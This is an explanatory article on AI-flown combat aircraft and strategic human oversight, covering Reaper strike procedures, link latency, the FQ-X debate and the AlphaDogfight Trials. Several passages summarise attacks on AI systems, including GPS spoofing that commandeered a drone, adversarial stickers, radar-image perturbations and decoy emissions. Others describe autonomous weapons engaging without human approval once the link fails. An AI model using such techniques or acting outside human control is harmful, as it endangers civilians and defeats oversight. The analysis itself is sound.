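# AI-Flown Combat Aircraft and Human Oversight at the Strategic Level

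## Background: how a remotely piloted aircraft is controlled, and what an AI-flown one would change

An AI-flown combat aircraft is a military aircraft with no one aboard, whose software finds targets, selects among them and uses weapons. No publicly known aircraft in 2026 does all of that without a person in or near the decision to use weapons. Software has flown fighter jets in mock combat and uncrewed jets have fired missiles in trials, but the rest is still being planned and debated. The main dispute about oversight concerns what happens if a person no longer approves each shot. Political leaders and senior commanders would then have to control the aircraft through what they decide before it fights and what they do afterwards, and it is far from obvious that this would give them enough control.

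A remotely piloted aircraft (RPA) has no one aboard; a crew elsewhere flies it over a data link. An uncrewed combat aerial vehicle (UCAV) is any aircraft with no one aboard that carries and uses weapons, so an armed RPA is also a UCAV ("unmanned" and "uninhabited" mean the same as "uncrewed"). A platform-integrated system is a UCAV that combines sensing, target identification, tactical decision-making and weapons in one airframe and can complete an engagement without outside help. Its software has two separate jobs. Flight autonomy keeps the aircraft flying safely, and mission autonomy decides what it does to carry out its task. Armed forces call the sequence of steps in an attack (find, fix, track, target, engage, assess) the kill chain.

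The United States tried arming remotely piloted vehicles in the early 1970s, according to *Armed uninhabited aerial vehicles and the challenges of autonomy* (Barrie, Ebert and colleagues, 2021). The effort ended because the design was too ambitious and the 1979 arms treaty with the Soviet Union treated the aircraft as a cruise missile. An MQ-1 Predator first launched a Hellfire missile in February 2001. By 2021, at least 20 countries had armed uncrewed aircraft.

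### One strike by a Reaper

The MQ-9 Reaper, the Predator's larger successor, is a remotely piloted propeller aircraft with a 66-foot wingspan that carries guided bombs and up to eight Hellfires. The U.S. Air Force's fact sheet *MQ-9 Reaper* describes a basic crew of a pilot, who controls the aircraft and commands the mission, and a sensor operator, who runs the cameras and guides the weapons. Usually, one crew at an airfield near the fighting handles take-off and landing over a direct radio link, and another in the United States flies the rest of the mission by satellite.

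John Duray, an Air Force lieutenant colonel with long experience of the MQ-9 Reaper, described several real strikes in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Remotely Piloted Aircraft* (2020), with some details obscured for security. In one, four Reapers attacked a jihadi training camp in a canyon whose floor was only 15 feet wide. Outside intelligence sources carried out the first step, finding the camp. Commanders at first wanted to use bombers or fighters, though Reapers were already watching the area daily.

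Fixing a target means establishing exactly where it is, and tracking it means continuing to follow it. Both tasks fall mainly to the sensor operator, who uses infrared and daylight cameras and a laser. The cameras' view is narrow, and is commonly compared to looking down through a soda straw (Mayer, 2015, *The new killer drones*). Crews sometimes compensate by using several aircraft. In one operation, American forces planned to kill a terrorist leader in the roughly 15 seconds between his motorcycle leaving the main road and reaching his courtyard. One Reaper followed the motorcycle, a second watched a road junction that might delay him, and the crew of a third used both video feeds to time its approach and shoot.

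At the targeting step, someone has to confirm the target and permit the attack. When a crew is supporting troops, that person is often a joint terminal attack controller, a specialist on the ground who directs air strikes. In MilitarySpot's account of such a mission, the controller confirms the target and clears the crew to attack. In his account of the canyon, Duray mentions no controller, only an "outside clearance authority". The engagement decision (the decision to use a weapon against a particular target) therefore belongs to a chain of people that ends with the pilot.

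Then the pilot squeezes the trigger and the sensor operator holds the laser on the target. A laser-guided Hellfire flies towards the spot of reflected light, so a person keeps steering it after launch. That person need not belong to the crew that fired. At the canyon, one Reaper crew launched a missile at a group it had never seen, because another crew had tracked the group and could guide the missile in. Crews use the same cameras to assess the results. They saw survivors and attacked again, the last time two hours later, against eight men in a ravine. Duray reports that about 85 percent of the fighters died and the rest were wounded. He was arguing for wider use of the aircraft, and his is the only account of the strike, so it is more useful as an illustration of how the work is divided than as evidence of how well the strike went.

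The same division of work went badly wrong in Kabul on 29 August 2021, during the American evacuation. A strike cell, a team that directs attacks from a distance, had followed a white Toyota around the city. Analysts saw the driver load heavy containers and feared a bomb, but Coffee or Die, a magazine on military affairs, reports that the containers now appear to have held water. *Review Of Kabul Airstrike Calls For Targeting Process Changes*, by Everstine, confirms that the aircraft was an MQ-9. Its missile killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The driver was an aid worker. The Air Force's inspector general, Sami Said, attributed the strike to a series of errors, including, according to JURIST's *Military investigation finds US Kabul drone strike caused by errors* (2021), the failure to notice a child right before the strike. Humans were involved at every step, and the need for their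 approval gave them a chance to catch the mistake, but nobody did.

### The satellite link and its delay

Every step above depends on a two-way link. The uplink carries commands to the aircraft, and the downlink returns its position, condition and video. Baghal, in a research paper for the Air Force's staff college, notes that full-motion video takes up a great deal of satellite bandwidth. A command travels from the ground control station through cables to a satellite terminal, up to the satellite and down to the aircraft, and video returns by the same route.

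Thirtyacre's *Remotely Piloted Aircraft C2 Latency during Air-to-Air Combat* puts the one-way delay between pilot and aircraft at 0.25 to 1.0 second, a range taken from a 2005 Dutch report. The lower figure is close to the physical minimum for a link through a geostationary satellite, because light takes about a quarter of a second to travel the 36,000 or so kilometres up and back down. The delay applies in both directions, so what the pilot sees is already old and his response arrives late. The full loop therefore takes between half a second and two seconds, plus the time he needs to think.

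Control delay hardly matters when the target is a parked truck. To measure its effect in a dogfight, Thirtyacre, a retired Air Force colonel, had 29 experienced fighter pilots each fly twelve simulated engagements against a computer-flown opponent, with six levels of delay between the controls and the aircraft. Half the fights began head-on at 450 knots and half side by side at 250. He scored each fight on the aircraft's relative positions, from 1.0 when the pilot was directly behind the opponent and pointing at it to -1.0 for the reverse. In the fights that began at 450 knots, a round-trip delay of 1.25 seconds lowered the score by 0.406. He argues that a drop of that size would probably mean losing to an evenly matched aircraft. Pilots knew where they wanted to point the aircraft but rolled past it, and at longer delays they also lost control of their speed.

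In slow fights every increase in delay worsened performance, while in fast ones the scores were about the same at 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0 second. Thirtyacre gave his pilots a better aircraft than the enemy's, and they often flew it to its limits to escape trouble caused by the delay. His results therefore measure lost performance and do not predict who wins. He also expects close-in dogfights to be rare.

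Satellites in low orbit may shorten the delay between pilot and aircraft. In December 2022 the Reaper's maker, General Atomics, tested an MQ-9A with such a link, and SatNews' *GA-ASI flight tests LEO SATCOM on MQ-9A* (2023) reports the company's claim of significantly lower latency, without a figure. An enemy can still attack a faster link. Mayer lists jamming, cyber attack, strikes on ground stations, and false GPS signals, which a University of Texas team used to commandeer a drone. He concluded in 2015 that a move towards greater autonomy looked almost inevitable, and more than a decade later autonomy has advanced further in flying than in the use of weapons.

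### What a Reaper does when the link fails

A Reaper that loses its uplink flies an "emergency mission", a list of waypoints that its crew sends up beforehand and updates during the flight. The U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation* reconstructs how an MQ-9A in the Middle East followed such a list until it ran out of fuel on 6 May 2017.

The crew flying the satellite leg had handed the aircraft to the landing crew. The landing pilot tried to send a new emergency mission suited to the airfield and remembered seeing the message confirming transmission, but the mission never reached the aircraft. The landing crew also switched off the satellite modem to get ahead on the checklist, which permanently cut off the previous crew. Twenty minutes later, another Reaper, on the ground with its transmitter at high power, drowned out the downlink. The landing crew could no longer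 see what their aircraft was doing, so they followed procedure and shut off the uplink, expecting the aircraft to fly the short route they had planned.

The aircraft followed the previous crew's list of waypoints. The landing pilot had set waypoint one as the starting point, meaning the first point on his own list, but the previous crew's list was still aboard. That crew had left in its early points, as crews commonly did, and those points lay far back in the mission area. They also kept the aircraft's direct-link transmitters switched off, so work with the ground antenna could not bring the picture back. The Reaper climbed away with its landing gear down and crashed two hours and 13 minutes after the crew lost sight of it. Nobody was hurt, and the loss came to $10.3 million.

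The manufacturer found no malfunction in the aircraft. The aircraft had followed the last instructions it received, but the people responsible were mistaken about what those instructions were. For a Reaper, the damage from such a mistake is limited because the emergency mission only sets a flight route, and a crew on the ground fires the weapons. A similar mistake would be much more serious in an aircraft that could keep attacking after losing its link.

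Remotely piloted aircraft do not always behave as planned when they lose their link. C4ISRNET's *That second Predator crash in four days back in 2017* describes a Predator that lost its satellite link over Turkey in August 2017 and did not attempt its emergency mission. In a 2023 accident, an MQ-9 lost its uplink at the moment of touchdown and began to go around for another landing by itself. The U.S. Air Force board blamed both the lost link and the crew, who failed to follow the go-around procedure or check the throttle and pitch settings and then over-controlled the aircraft in a stall. The software and the crew each controlled the aircraft within a short period, and the failure occurred in the handover between them.

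### The same steps with everything aboard

Barrie and colleagues define the far end of this development as an autonomous weapon system that carries out a mission in a complex environment with no human support or intervention once deployed. Humans contribute only a high level of mission command beforehand. The system must be able to locate and categorise legitimate targets, and to abort an attack if, for example, civilian casualties would be disproportionate. Because of that last requirement, a machine that merely hits whatever matches a pattern would not qualify. Barrie and colleagues treat a system that meets the definition as a possible later result of machine learning, whose reliability was still an open technical problem when they wrote.

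If a platform-integrated system flew the canyon mission, somebody elsewhere would still have to choose the canyon, since "without outside help" applies to the engagement and not to the reason for the flight. Software aboard the aircraft would then search the sensor data for people and vehicles, fix their positions and follow them as they moved. It would compare what it detected with a description of legitimate targets that people had approved earlier, select a weapon and estimate who else was nearby. It would then release the weapon and guide it. Finally, it would judge from its own sensors whether the attack had succeeded, and use that judgment to decide whether to attack again. This last step gets little attention, but at the canyon it led to more attacks than the opening strike.

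An AI-flown aircraft can respond without waiting for a signal to cross a continent, and advocates add that machines decide faster than remote crews even without that delay. The aircraft still depends on its sensors, and Thirtyacre points out that late, inaccurate or jammed sensor data would affect an AI pilot much as link delay affects a remote human pilot.

Moving the crew's functions aboard the aircraft would also stop colleagues from advising the crew or objecting on the spot, as they can now. A Reaper's ground control station has room for visitors, and squadrons sometimes place extra people beside the two-person crew for difficult strikes. During an attempted hostage rescue that Duray recounts, a crew member from a different type of aircraft advised the Reaper crews from the operations centre.

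| | MQ-9 Reaper | Platform-integrated system |
|---|---|---|
| Link | Satellite for the mission, direct radio for take-off and landing; no attack without a link | Carries orders and reports; the engagement does not depend on it |
| Delay | 0.25 to 1.0 second each way (Thirtyacre) | No link delay in the engagement; sensing and computing still take time |
| Crew | Pilot and sensor operator, plus a launch-and-recovery crew | None during the engagement; people plan the mission beforehand |
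| Target identification | Crew and analysts, often with a controller on the ground | Onboard software, using descriptions that people approved earlier |
| Weapon release | Pilot pulls the trigger after clearance | Software releases the weapon within preset limits |
| Behaviour on link loss | Flies a preset emergency route | Continues, waits or returns, according to its orders |
| Place of human judgment | Before, during and after each strike | Before the flight and after it |

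The left-hand column describes an aircraft whose family has flown millions of hours, while the right-hand column describes a concept. Many programmes fall between the two, such as those for uncrewed jets that take direction from a pilot flying nearby.

### In, on and out of the loop

People usually describe these differences by where the human stands in relation to the "loop", the cycle of observing, deciding and acting. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each engagement. With a human on the loop, the system can engage by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, no person takes part once someone has activated the system.

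These labels fit individual functions better than whole aircraft, and applying them to a whole aircraft, as people often do, causes confusion. On the way to a target, a combat aircraft's software may hold course and avoid terrain with nobody involved. If a missile approaches, it may release decoys on its own, while an operator can switch that function off. It may still be unable to drop a bomb until a person approves. The human is then out of the loop for navigation, on the loop for defence and in the loop for attack, all at the same time. Even the Reaper, which is not usually considered autonomous, flies its emergency mission with no human taking part. Saying that an aircraft "has a human in the loop" is therefore not very informative without naming the function.

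The label can also change in flight without anyone intending it. A supervisor on the loop can stop an attack only if he can see it coming, has time to react and can get a command through. He is effectively out of the loop if the link fails, or if it works with a two-second delay while the software identifies and attacks a target in one second. Human control is more reliable when the person is in the loop, because the attack waits for his approval, but that approval is only as good as the information behind it. The people who approved the Kabul strike were in the loop, but the information they had was wrong.

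### Whether one aircraft can be a system of systems

The platform-integrated aircraft has been called a "single-platform system of systems". In engineering, "system of systems" has a reasonably strict meaning. Maier (1998), in *Architecting Principles for Systems-of-Systems*, noted that on a loose reading almost anything qualifies, even a personal computer, since its disk drive, monitor and processor are each systems. He therefore proposed two criteria. The first is operational independence, which means that each component must still do something useful for its owner if the whole is taken apart. The second is managerial independence, which means that the components actually do operate separately, and that their owners acquire them separately and run them at least partly for their own purposes.

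Size, complexity and distance do not come into it. A national air-defence network with its own radars, missile batteries and command centres can pass, provided that no single authority has stripped out everything that would let them work alone. An individual missile fails, because its motor, body and sensor have no independent working life. The subsystems of one combat aircraft normally fail for the same reason. A targeting computer with no aircraft around it identifies nothing, and one air force buys and runs the lot as a unit. (A missile or sensor pod can move to another aircraft, but it is no more use on its own for that.)

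Later usage of "system of systems" is broader. IEEE's *Systems Of Systems* lists four types, including a "directed" type with central management. Even in that type the parts keep some independence of operation, so the aircraft's subsystems still do not qualify. The phrase does describe where the aircraft's functions came from. In the motorcycle strike, three aircraft, each with its own crew, divided the work of following the target, watching the junction and shooting. When one airframe performs all three functions, the separate systems are gone, so "integrated" describes the result better.

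A group of such aircraft, however, might count as a directed system of systems, since each could fight alone. Maier described something close to this as one extreme of air defence, in which each weapon could have its own sensors and operate independently, constrained only by rules of engagement fixed in advance (orders that say when and against whom force may be used). He noted that this decentralised version does not collapse when somebody destroys the command centre, but it cannot match weapons to targets across the whole battle. It also lacks a form of oversight that exists when separate organisations each control part of an attack, since any of them can withhold its part.

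### Legal duties and levels of decision

Whoever makes the engagement decision, the First Additional Protocol of 1977 to the Geneva Conventions sets out three duties that the law of armed conflict imposes on an attack. The United States never ratified the Protocol but accepts the basic duties as customary law. Distinction means directing attacks only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Precautions means taking constant care. The attacker must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and timing that reduce civilian harm, warn civilians where circumstances permit, and call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or the harm would be excessive.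 Because proportionality depends on "expected" harm and "anticipated" advantage, an attack is judged by what the attacker could reasonably know at the time. That is how the inspector general could call the Kabul strike a mistake and, as Janes reports, find no violation of law. This standard also presupposes a person who forms those expectations. If software makes the final selection, that person is presumably the commander who sent the aircraft, who has to judge harm and advantage hours in advance, before the circumstances of the attack are known.

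Military decisions are also made at different levels. Tactical decisions concern the immediate fight, such as which aircraft shoots, from what direction and with which missile. Operational decisions arrange many such fights into a campaign and settle which targets to pursue, in what order and with what forces. At the strategic level, political leaders and the most senior commanders decide whether to use force at all, where and for what purpose. For AI-flown aircraft, strategic governance means these leaders' and commanders' control over whether, where, when, against what and within what limits a system may fight, and over what happens if it makes a mistake.

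With remotely piloted aircraft, the levels of command have tended to merge, since anyone with access to the video can join in. Duray complains that senior commanders have tried to control where aircraft fly, where weapons land and even where the camera points. He wants them to state the result they need and leave the execution to the crews. For the Kabul strike, it is hard to establish from public accounts who made the decision. Janes places the strike cell in Qatar and reports that General Chris Donahue, the ground commander at the airport, approved the launch. Coffee or Die reports that General Kenneth McKenzie, then head of U.S. Central Command, attributed the decision to the strike cell's commander, who was on the ground in Kabul. According to the U.S. Department of War's account, McKenzie accepted full responsibility as the senior commander for the region.

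A platform-integrated system would separate the strategic and tactical levels of command again. Software would make the tactical decisions, and a general could not choose the camera angle because he would have no video feed. His instructions would have to be loaded before take-off, in a form that the software could apply to a street nobody had seen yet.

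## The FQ-X proposal of 2014 and its author's later doubts

In 2014 Michael Byrnes, an American captain and Reaper instructor with more than 2,000 hours on Predator and Reaper drones, proposed handing an entire dogfight to software. His article *Nightfall*, in the U.S. Air Force's *Air & Space Power Journal*, described an imaginary UCAV called the FQ-X and argued that no human pilot could win a direct contest with it (Byrnes, 2014). The Week's *This laser-armed drone could blow fighter jets out of the sky* called his idea a "controversial proposal". Eleven years later he co-wrote a paper that dismisses the Air Force's near-term hopes for such aircraft as "fantastical".

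Byrnes designed the FQ-X on paper, using technologies that were mostly still in laboratories. It would be small, light and fast, with a structure of carbon-nanotube composite and a skin containing metamaterials, which bend radio waves around an object instead of reflecting them. Its radar would send pulses too weak for the target to detect, and banks of graphics processors would assemble the echoes into a picture. Byrnes wrote that an F-22 fighter could perform about 5 billion operations a second and that commercial graphics chips could do the same radar work 10 to 100 times faster.

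The FQ-X would then close to gun range and put a single explosive round into a chosen part of the enemy aircraft, such as the front of its engine. Byrnes chose guns because pilots regard the close dogfight as the most artistic part of their work, and he reasoned that if software could win there, it could probably handle the simpler parts too.

### The four premises

The proposal's main premise is decision speed. John Boyd, an American fighter pilot and theorist, described combat as a repeating cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, known as the OODA loop. The side that completes the cycle faster and more accurately gains the advantage. Byrnes wrote that people take 200 to 300 milliseconds to react to a simple stimulus, while a computer could make millions of corrections in the same time. If Boyd was right, machines would "inevitably outfly" people. Byrnes cited a 2008 MIT experiment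 as evidence that software could learn air combat. In it, a program learned on its own to manoeuvre a small uncrewed aircraft into a firing position. He rated the technology at level three on the Pentagon's nine-step readiness scale, roughly a proof of concept in the laboratory.

He added that an aircraft without a pilot can manoeuvre harder. A tight turn presses a pilot into the seat with several times his weight and drains blood from his brain, and people tolerate the opposite force, negative G, even less well. The strength of the FQ-X's structure would set its limits instead, so it could manoeuvre violently in either direction.

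The economic case for the FQ-X rested on its gun. Two cannon rounds cost about $20, against about $300,000 for an AIM-9X missile. If every round hit a vital part, one FQ-X with a few hundred rounds and enough fuel could destroy an entire fleet. Byrnes admitted in a note that aiming this precisely would be the hardest part of the design after the AI, and the greatest risk to the project. If it failed, engineers would have to redesign the aircraft around missiles, and the FQ-X might lose much of its value.

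The last premise is that the FQ-X would not depend on a data link. It could switch off its links during an engagement so that its transmissions did not reveal it. Because its piloting software would be aboard, it would also avoid the control delay that Thirtyacre measured.

Byrnes therefore concluded that a country that rejected machine pilots on emotional grounds would be at risk from a rival that did not, and he saw little reason for anyone to buy another generation of crewed fighters. He set no date and allowed that the technology might take 30 years. He limited his argument to air combat, because finding an aircraft against an almost empty sky is far simpler than finding a target on cluttered ground.

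### What the operator would still decide

Byrnes wanted to keep people in the decision to kill. He suggested dividing an engagement into five phases adapted from a study of how wolves hunt (searching, stalking, closure, capture, and kill) and setting a level of autonomy for each. The aircraft would stay silent for as much of the fight as possible and contact its operator when the moral question outweighed the tactical risk. Alternatively, it could fire freely at uncrewed enemy aircraft but need the operator's consent to take a human life. He compared this to close air support, where ground controllers already give pilots more or less freedom depending on the type of attack.

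Both arrangements sacrifice some of the advantages assumed in the premises. The aircraft has to transmit to ask for consent, possibly when radio silence matters most. Over a satellite link, the delay alone would be longer than the quarter of a second an opponent takes to react. The rule about uncrewed enemies works only if the software can tell whether anyone is inside the other aircraft. Byrnes did not specify which phases would need consent. An operator who gave it before the aircraft closed in would avoid the delay, but he would be approving a fight without being able to see its last and fastest part.

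Byrnes thought responsibility was easy to assign when the aircraft worked as intended. It would be carrying out its commander's will, and responsibility would run from the operator up the chain of command. For errors, where responsibility was harder to assign, he cited a 1994 case in which American fighters shot down two American Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing 26 people. Nobody went to jail, because so many people, procedures and machines had contributed to the error. The FQ-X would carry its commander's rules in digital form, which people could check more closely than spoken orders. Byrnes still warned that the armed forces had to plan in advance how they would take responsibility for the aircraft's actions.

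Byrnes had not changed his mind a year later. In *Dark Horizon* (2015), he imagined a person giving a commander's intent to a machine pilot and monitoring its performance. He argued that aircraft flown by machines would never reach their potential if the Air Force kept them as assistants to crewed ones.

### Kreuzer's reply

In *Nightfall and the Cloud*, Michael Kreuzer (2015), an Air Force major, conceded that basic air combat is largely algorithmic. Junior pilots learn textbook manoeuvres, which programmers could conceivably automate. The FQ-X, however, needed software that could adapt to an enemy who departed from the textbook. In Kreuzer's view, the MIT program only looked intelligent, because it calculated within assumptions its designers had chosen. He also pointed out that experts and amateurs had been predicting since the 1940s that human-level AI was about a generation away.

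Those failed forecasts are a good reason to distrust predicted dates, but they do not show that a dogfight requires human-level AI. Software beat an experienced F-16 pilot in a simulated dogfight in 2020, although it had perfect information about its opponent. Kreuzer's argument that other barriers would outlast the technical ones has held up better.

He doubted that a capable UCAV would be cheap. One able to survive against modern fighters would need much of the same equipment, so he expected savings of some percentage, not a tenfold reduction. Enthusiasts often said that one F-22 cost as much as 85 Predators, but the two aircraft do different jobs. One of his examples was the Global Hawk, an uncrewed reconnaissance jet. It cost $40,600 per flight hour in 2010, more than the $31,000 for the crewed U-2, but his own table puts it at $18,900 by 2013.

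Using uncrewed aircraft could also have political drawbacks, because an ally or an enemy may read it as a sign of weak commitment. Georgia lost four reconnaissance RPAs to hostile fire before its 2008 war with Russia. United Nations investigators faulted Russia for an illegal shoot-down but also faulted Georgia for aggravating the crisis by flying the aircraft. Kreuzer thought Russia would have faced much stronger condemnation if they had carried pilots. People were flying those aircraft remotely, though, so the drawback comes from having nobody aboard and would apply to a Reaper as much as to an AI-flown aircraft.

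Kreuzer objected on legal grounds that a state must control its forces and answer for what they do. The Hague rules of 1899 and 1907 require even militias to have a commander who is responsible for his subordinates. Nobody can punish a machine, so he doubted that governments or the public would let one make decisions that could amount to a crime or widen a war. He was more open to autonomy in air combat. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns against autonomous weapons, had distinguished existing "automatic" defences, such as the Phalanx gun that protects warships from missiles, from future autonomous weapons. Kreuzer argued that, by the same logic, a network of UCAVs defending a block of airspace should be acceptable. Offensive air-to-air missions might follow, if humans controlled the network and remained accountable for it. That standard is looser than human approval of every shot, and it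 brings him closer to Byrnes than their disagreement over AI suggests.

The organisational barrier was the Air Force. New methods spread only as fast as the officers who understand them rise in rank, and RPA pilots had lower promotion rates than other pilots. Veterans' groups had also objected when a new medal that RPA crews could earn was ranked above the Purple Heart. Byrnes agreed entirely about the organisational barrier. In a 2015 article based partly on a survey of 114 pilots and sensor operators, he reported that nearly 70 percent of RPA pilots planned to leave, although he had no comparison group from other aircraft.

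Kreuzer instead proposed a mixed force whose proportions would change during a war. Crewed aircraft would fly throughout. Semi-autonomous UCAVs would have the largest role at the start, when enemy aircraft were dangerous and targets were relatively easy to identify. RPAs would take over as the air threat faded and the remaining ground targets became harder to distinguish from civilians.

### Perception, data and deception

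Browne, Harp and colleagues, in *Ready, Fire, Aim* (2025), make a much more detailed technical case than Kreuzer did. Byrnes, by then a lieutenant colonel with a doctorate, co-wrote the paper with three other serving Air Force officers. The four support military AI in general but object to building a future force around aircraft meant to do a fighter pilot's job at the front of a battle when nobody has shown that software can do it.

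The first problem they raise is perception. In air combat, a pilot must work out what is happening across hundreds of miles from contradictory sources. A display may show a friendly aircraft as an enemy, an aircraft where there is none, or empty sky where someone is flying. Experienced pilots notice when the picture does not make sense, and look for more information or act cautiously until they have it. Browne and colleagues argue that tests of AI dogfighting have skipped this work by giving the software the opponent's position. As a warning, they cite a fatal Tesla crash in 2019, in which the car's vision system failed to consistently track a lorry crossing the road. The car never braked, although a person could have seen the lorry for five seconds.

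This is the clearest break with 2014, when Byrnes called the air an "extremely sterile" environment. The two descriptions are less contradictory than they look, because they concern different stages of combat. Byrnes built his original case on the gunfight, where a camera a few hundred metres behind a fighter has an easy background. The later paper is about everything a pilot has to understand before reaching a gunfight. A radar operator trying to decide whose aircraft is 80 miles away while being jammed does not have such a clear background.

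Software learns from examples, and examples of air combat are scarce. The last two documented American air-to-air kills of crewed fighters were in 1999 and 2017. Much of the other data is classified, unlabelled or out of date. Simulation can produce more, but a simulator contains only the physics and enemy behaviour that its builders know about. Browne and colleagues illustrate the danger with a breast-cancer detector whose accuracy fell from 93 to 70 percent at a new hospital, where the lighting, patients and photography were different. Instructors train human wingmen to deal with situations they have never seen, but according to the paper, current software cannot do this.

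The paper overstates that claim by stating that the most advanced algorithms can only "regurgitate training data in complex ways". The MIT program that Byrnes had cited found its manoeuvres by experiment, and a program of that kind can produce tactics nobody showed it. However, it cannot practise against an enemy capability that its simulator lacks.

The third problem is that people can deliberately fool AI systems. Researchers made an image classifier classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign, with over 90 percent confidence, by putting small stickers on it. Others, without knowing how the target software worked, made imperceptible changes to radar images that caused it to misidentify military vehicles up to 64 percent of the time. Marines got past an experimental surveillance system by walking in a cardboard box, carrying branches or turning somersaults. Adversarial strategies also beat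 KataGo, a superhuman program for the board game Go, in more than 97 percent of games. Browne and colleagues credit this result to amateur players.

Each of these weaknesses makes the others worse. For example, an enemy might fly a decoy that imitates a friendly fighter's radar emissions. The aircraft's sensors give an incomplete picture, so its software fills the gaps from its training. Because the training data contain nothing like this new trick, the software chooses the nearest familiar category, perhaps with such high confidence that a supervisor sees no reason to check. Flight recordings may not reveal the error, since they come from the same sensors. Every other aircraft running that software is vulnerable to the same trick. In 2014 Byrnes had counted shared software as a strength because the remaining aircraft would learn from each loss, but that depends on someone or something working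 out why the aircraft was lost before the enemy repeats the attack.

Browne and colleagues make three recommendations:

- The Air Force should keep tactical autonomy in research and testing until it has worked in realistic combat conditions, against all three problems, to the satisfaction of the people who would use it.
- It should buy early uncrewed wingmen, which still need human oversight, only in the numbers required for experiments, and treat highly autonomous aircraft as a separate purchase.
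- It should continue to fund alternatives, including data links, better controls for operators, new weapons and advanced crewed fighters.

Uncrewed reconnaissance and transport aircraft would also let the Air Force start with easier work. Like a robot fighter, they need software for taxiing, take-off, cruise and landing, and the Air Force could perfect it on them first.

The recommendations are hard to reconcile with the paper's strongest language. Browne and colleagues call the three problems "closer to insurmountable barriers than mere technical hurdles", yet they set milestones for overcoming them and accept that research may find effective uses. Their evidence supports the milestones, because it shows that public tests have not covered the hard parts of the job. This makes large purchases unwise but does not show that the job is impossible.

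### The self-driving comparison in 2026

Much of the case for pessimism rests on a comparison with self-driving cars. Browne and colleagues wrote that companies had spent over $100 billion since 2010, but Waymo and Cruise had "yet to successfully deploy fully autonomous vehicles" even in carefully mapped cities, and Tesla's system still needed a driver to watch it. By this reasoning, software that cannot handle streets where some 16-year-olds are allowed to drive is unlikely to handle an air battle.

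For Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, the premise was already shaky when they wrote and is plainly out of date now. Liberal.gr's *Waymo* reports that the company's paid rides rose from 50,000 a week in May 2024 to 500,000 less than two years later. *4 Million Trips Per Month* (Herger, 2026) reports that by September 2026 the company ran a commercial driverless service in 13 American metropolitan areas. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) describes state data showing 1,528,823 driverless rides in California that month.

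The safety record also looks good, though the most favorable figure comes from Waymo itself. *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (Carscoops, 2026) reports the company's comparison of its cars with human drivers. In Los Angeles, crashes tripled as the fleet grew, but *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (Enrico, 2026) reports that the rate per mile fell and that most crashes were minor. However, federal agencies have investigated how the cars behave around school buses, and police or firefighters in San Francisco occasionally have to deal with stalled ones.

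Self-driving cars no longer support the general claim that software falls well short of usefulness outside controlled conditions. They may support the narrower point about data better than before. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars now drive about 50 million miles a quarter, and the company can learn from any of them. Other road users mostly want to avoid a collision, and a car that cannot interpret its surroundings can usually stop, even if it blocks the street. The success of robotaxis is evidence that perception can become good enough with years of real experience in a fairly cooperative setting. A fighter has no comparable record to learn from, its opponent is trying to mislead it, and it cannot stop in the air to wait for help.

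### Autonomy with and without outside data

The 2025 objections apply to some kinds of autonomy more than others. If other aircraft and ground radars tell an uncrewed fighter where the enemy is, and a person identifies the target, its software mainly has to work out how to manoeuvre and when to shoot. This greatly reduces the perception problem but does not remove it, since Browne and colleagues deny that any reliable shared picture of a battle exists, and an enemy can jam or falsify the feed. The shortage of data also matters less for manoeuvre, because aerodynamics do not change when a war starts, though enemy tactics do. Better information does not solve the problem of deception, since KataGo lost at Go even though both players can see the whole board.

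All three objections apply fully to a platform-integrated system, because it has to complete the engagement without outside help. The FQ-X would be such a system if its links were switched off.

The least controversial of the original premises is that an aircraft can manoeuvre more freely without a pilot aboard, but this freedom is worth less if close dogfights are rare, as Thirtyacre expects. The $20 kill requires precise gun aiming, which remains a hope and depends on perceiving very fine detail.

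Decision speed is still a reason to have AI fly the aircraft, but it is a weaker reason to remove people from the decision to shoot. In *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), the American policy group ARI accepts that AI can speed up the OODA loop enough to affect tactical outcomes. But it notes that the Aegis and Patriot air-defence systems work in seconds and still leave a human supervisor time to intervene. ARI finds the case for acting without allowing time for human intervention clearest in defences against incoming munitions, such as systems on tanks that destroy a rocket within milliseconds. Speed also doesn't correct a wrong identification, and it leaves people less time to do so.

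Byrnes's argument that the aircraft must be able to operate without the link has held up best, and the 2025 paper reinforces it. Browne and colleagues object that tethering uncrewed aircraft to a nearby crewed fighter, as the Air Force now plans, gives up the ability to fight through jamming and makes the crewed fighter a more valuable target. But the link also carries the operator's consent and the outside data that would ease the perception problem. Byrnes's 2014 compromise, in which the aircraft goes silent and then contacts its operator at important moments, works only if the enemy has not jammed the link by then.

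## AI pilots in test aircraft, from AlphaDogfight to the VENOM F-16

Byrnes's claim that software could win a close dogfight was tested publicly in 2020, when the Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) held the AlphaDogfight Trials, a contest in which eight teams' programs flew simulated F-16s. DARPA and the Air Force then put similar software into real jets with a pilot aboard, and a German company and a Swedish one did the same in Europe. The tests have become steadily more realistic, but so far they have mainly tested flying and tactics against an opponent whose identity everyone already knew.

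### How a program learns to dogfight

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. At each step, the program receives a description of the situation, called the state, and chooses an action. It then receives a number, called the reward. Over many attempts, it adjusts its policy, the rule it uses to choose an action in each state, to collect more reward. Developers have to decide what to reward, but they don't need to demonstrate good moves.

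*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) describes PHANG-MAN, the program that Lockheed Martin entered in the trials. Its inputs included the position, speed and attitude of both aircraft, which the simulator supplied without sensor error. The program sent aileron, elevator, rudder and throttle commands to the F-16's flight control system 50 times per simulated second.

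In the contest, an aircraft did damage without bullets, by keeping its opponent inside a two-degree cone in front of its nose at a distance of 500 to 3,000 feet. The damage per second was (3,000 − d) / 2,500, where d is the distance in feet, so it fell from 1 at the nearest range to zero at the farthest. An aircraft lost if it ran out of "health" or dropped below 1,000 feet, and a fight that lasted 300 seconds was a draw. Keeping an opponent in the cone is much easier than the precise gunnery that Byrnes wanted from the FQ-X.

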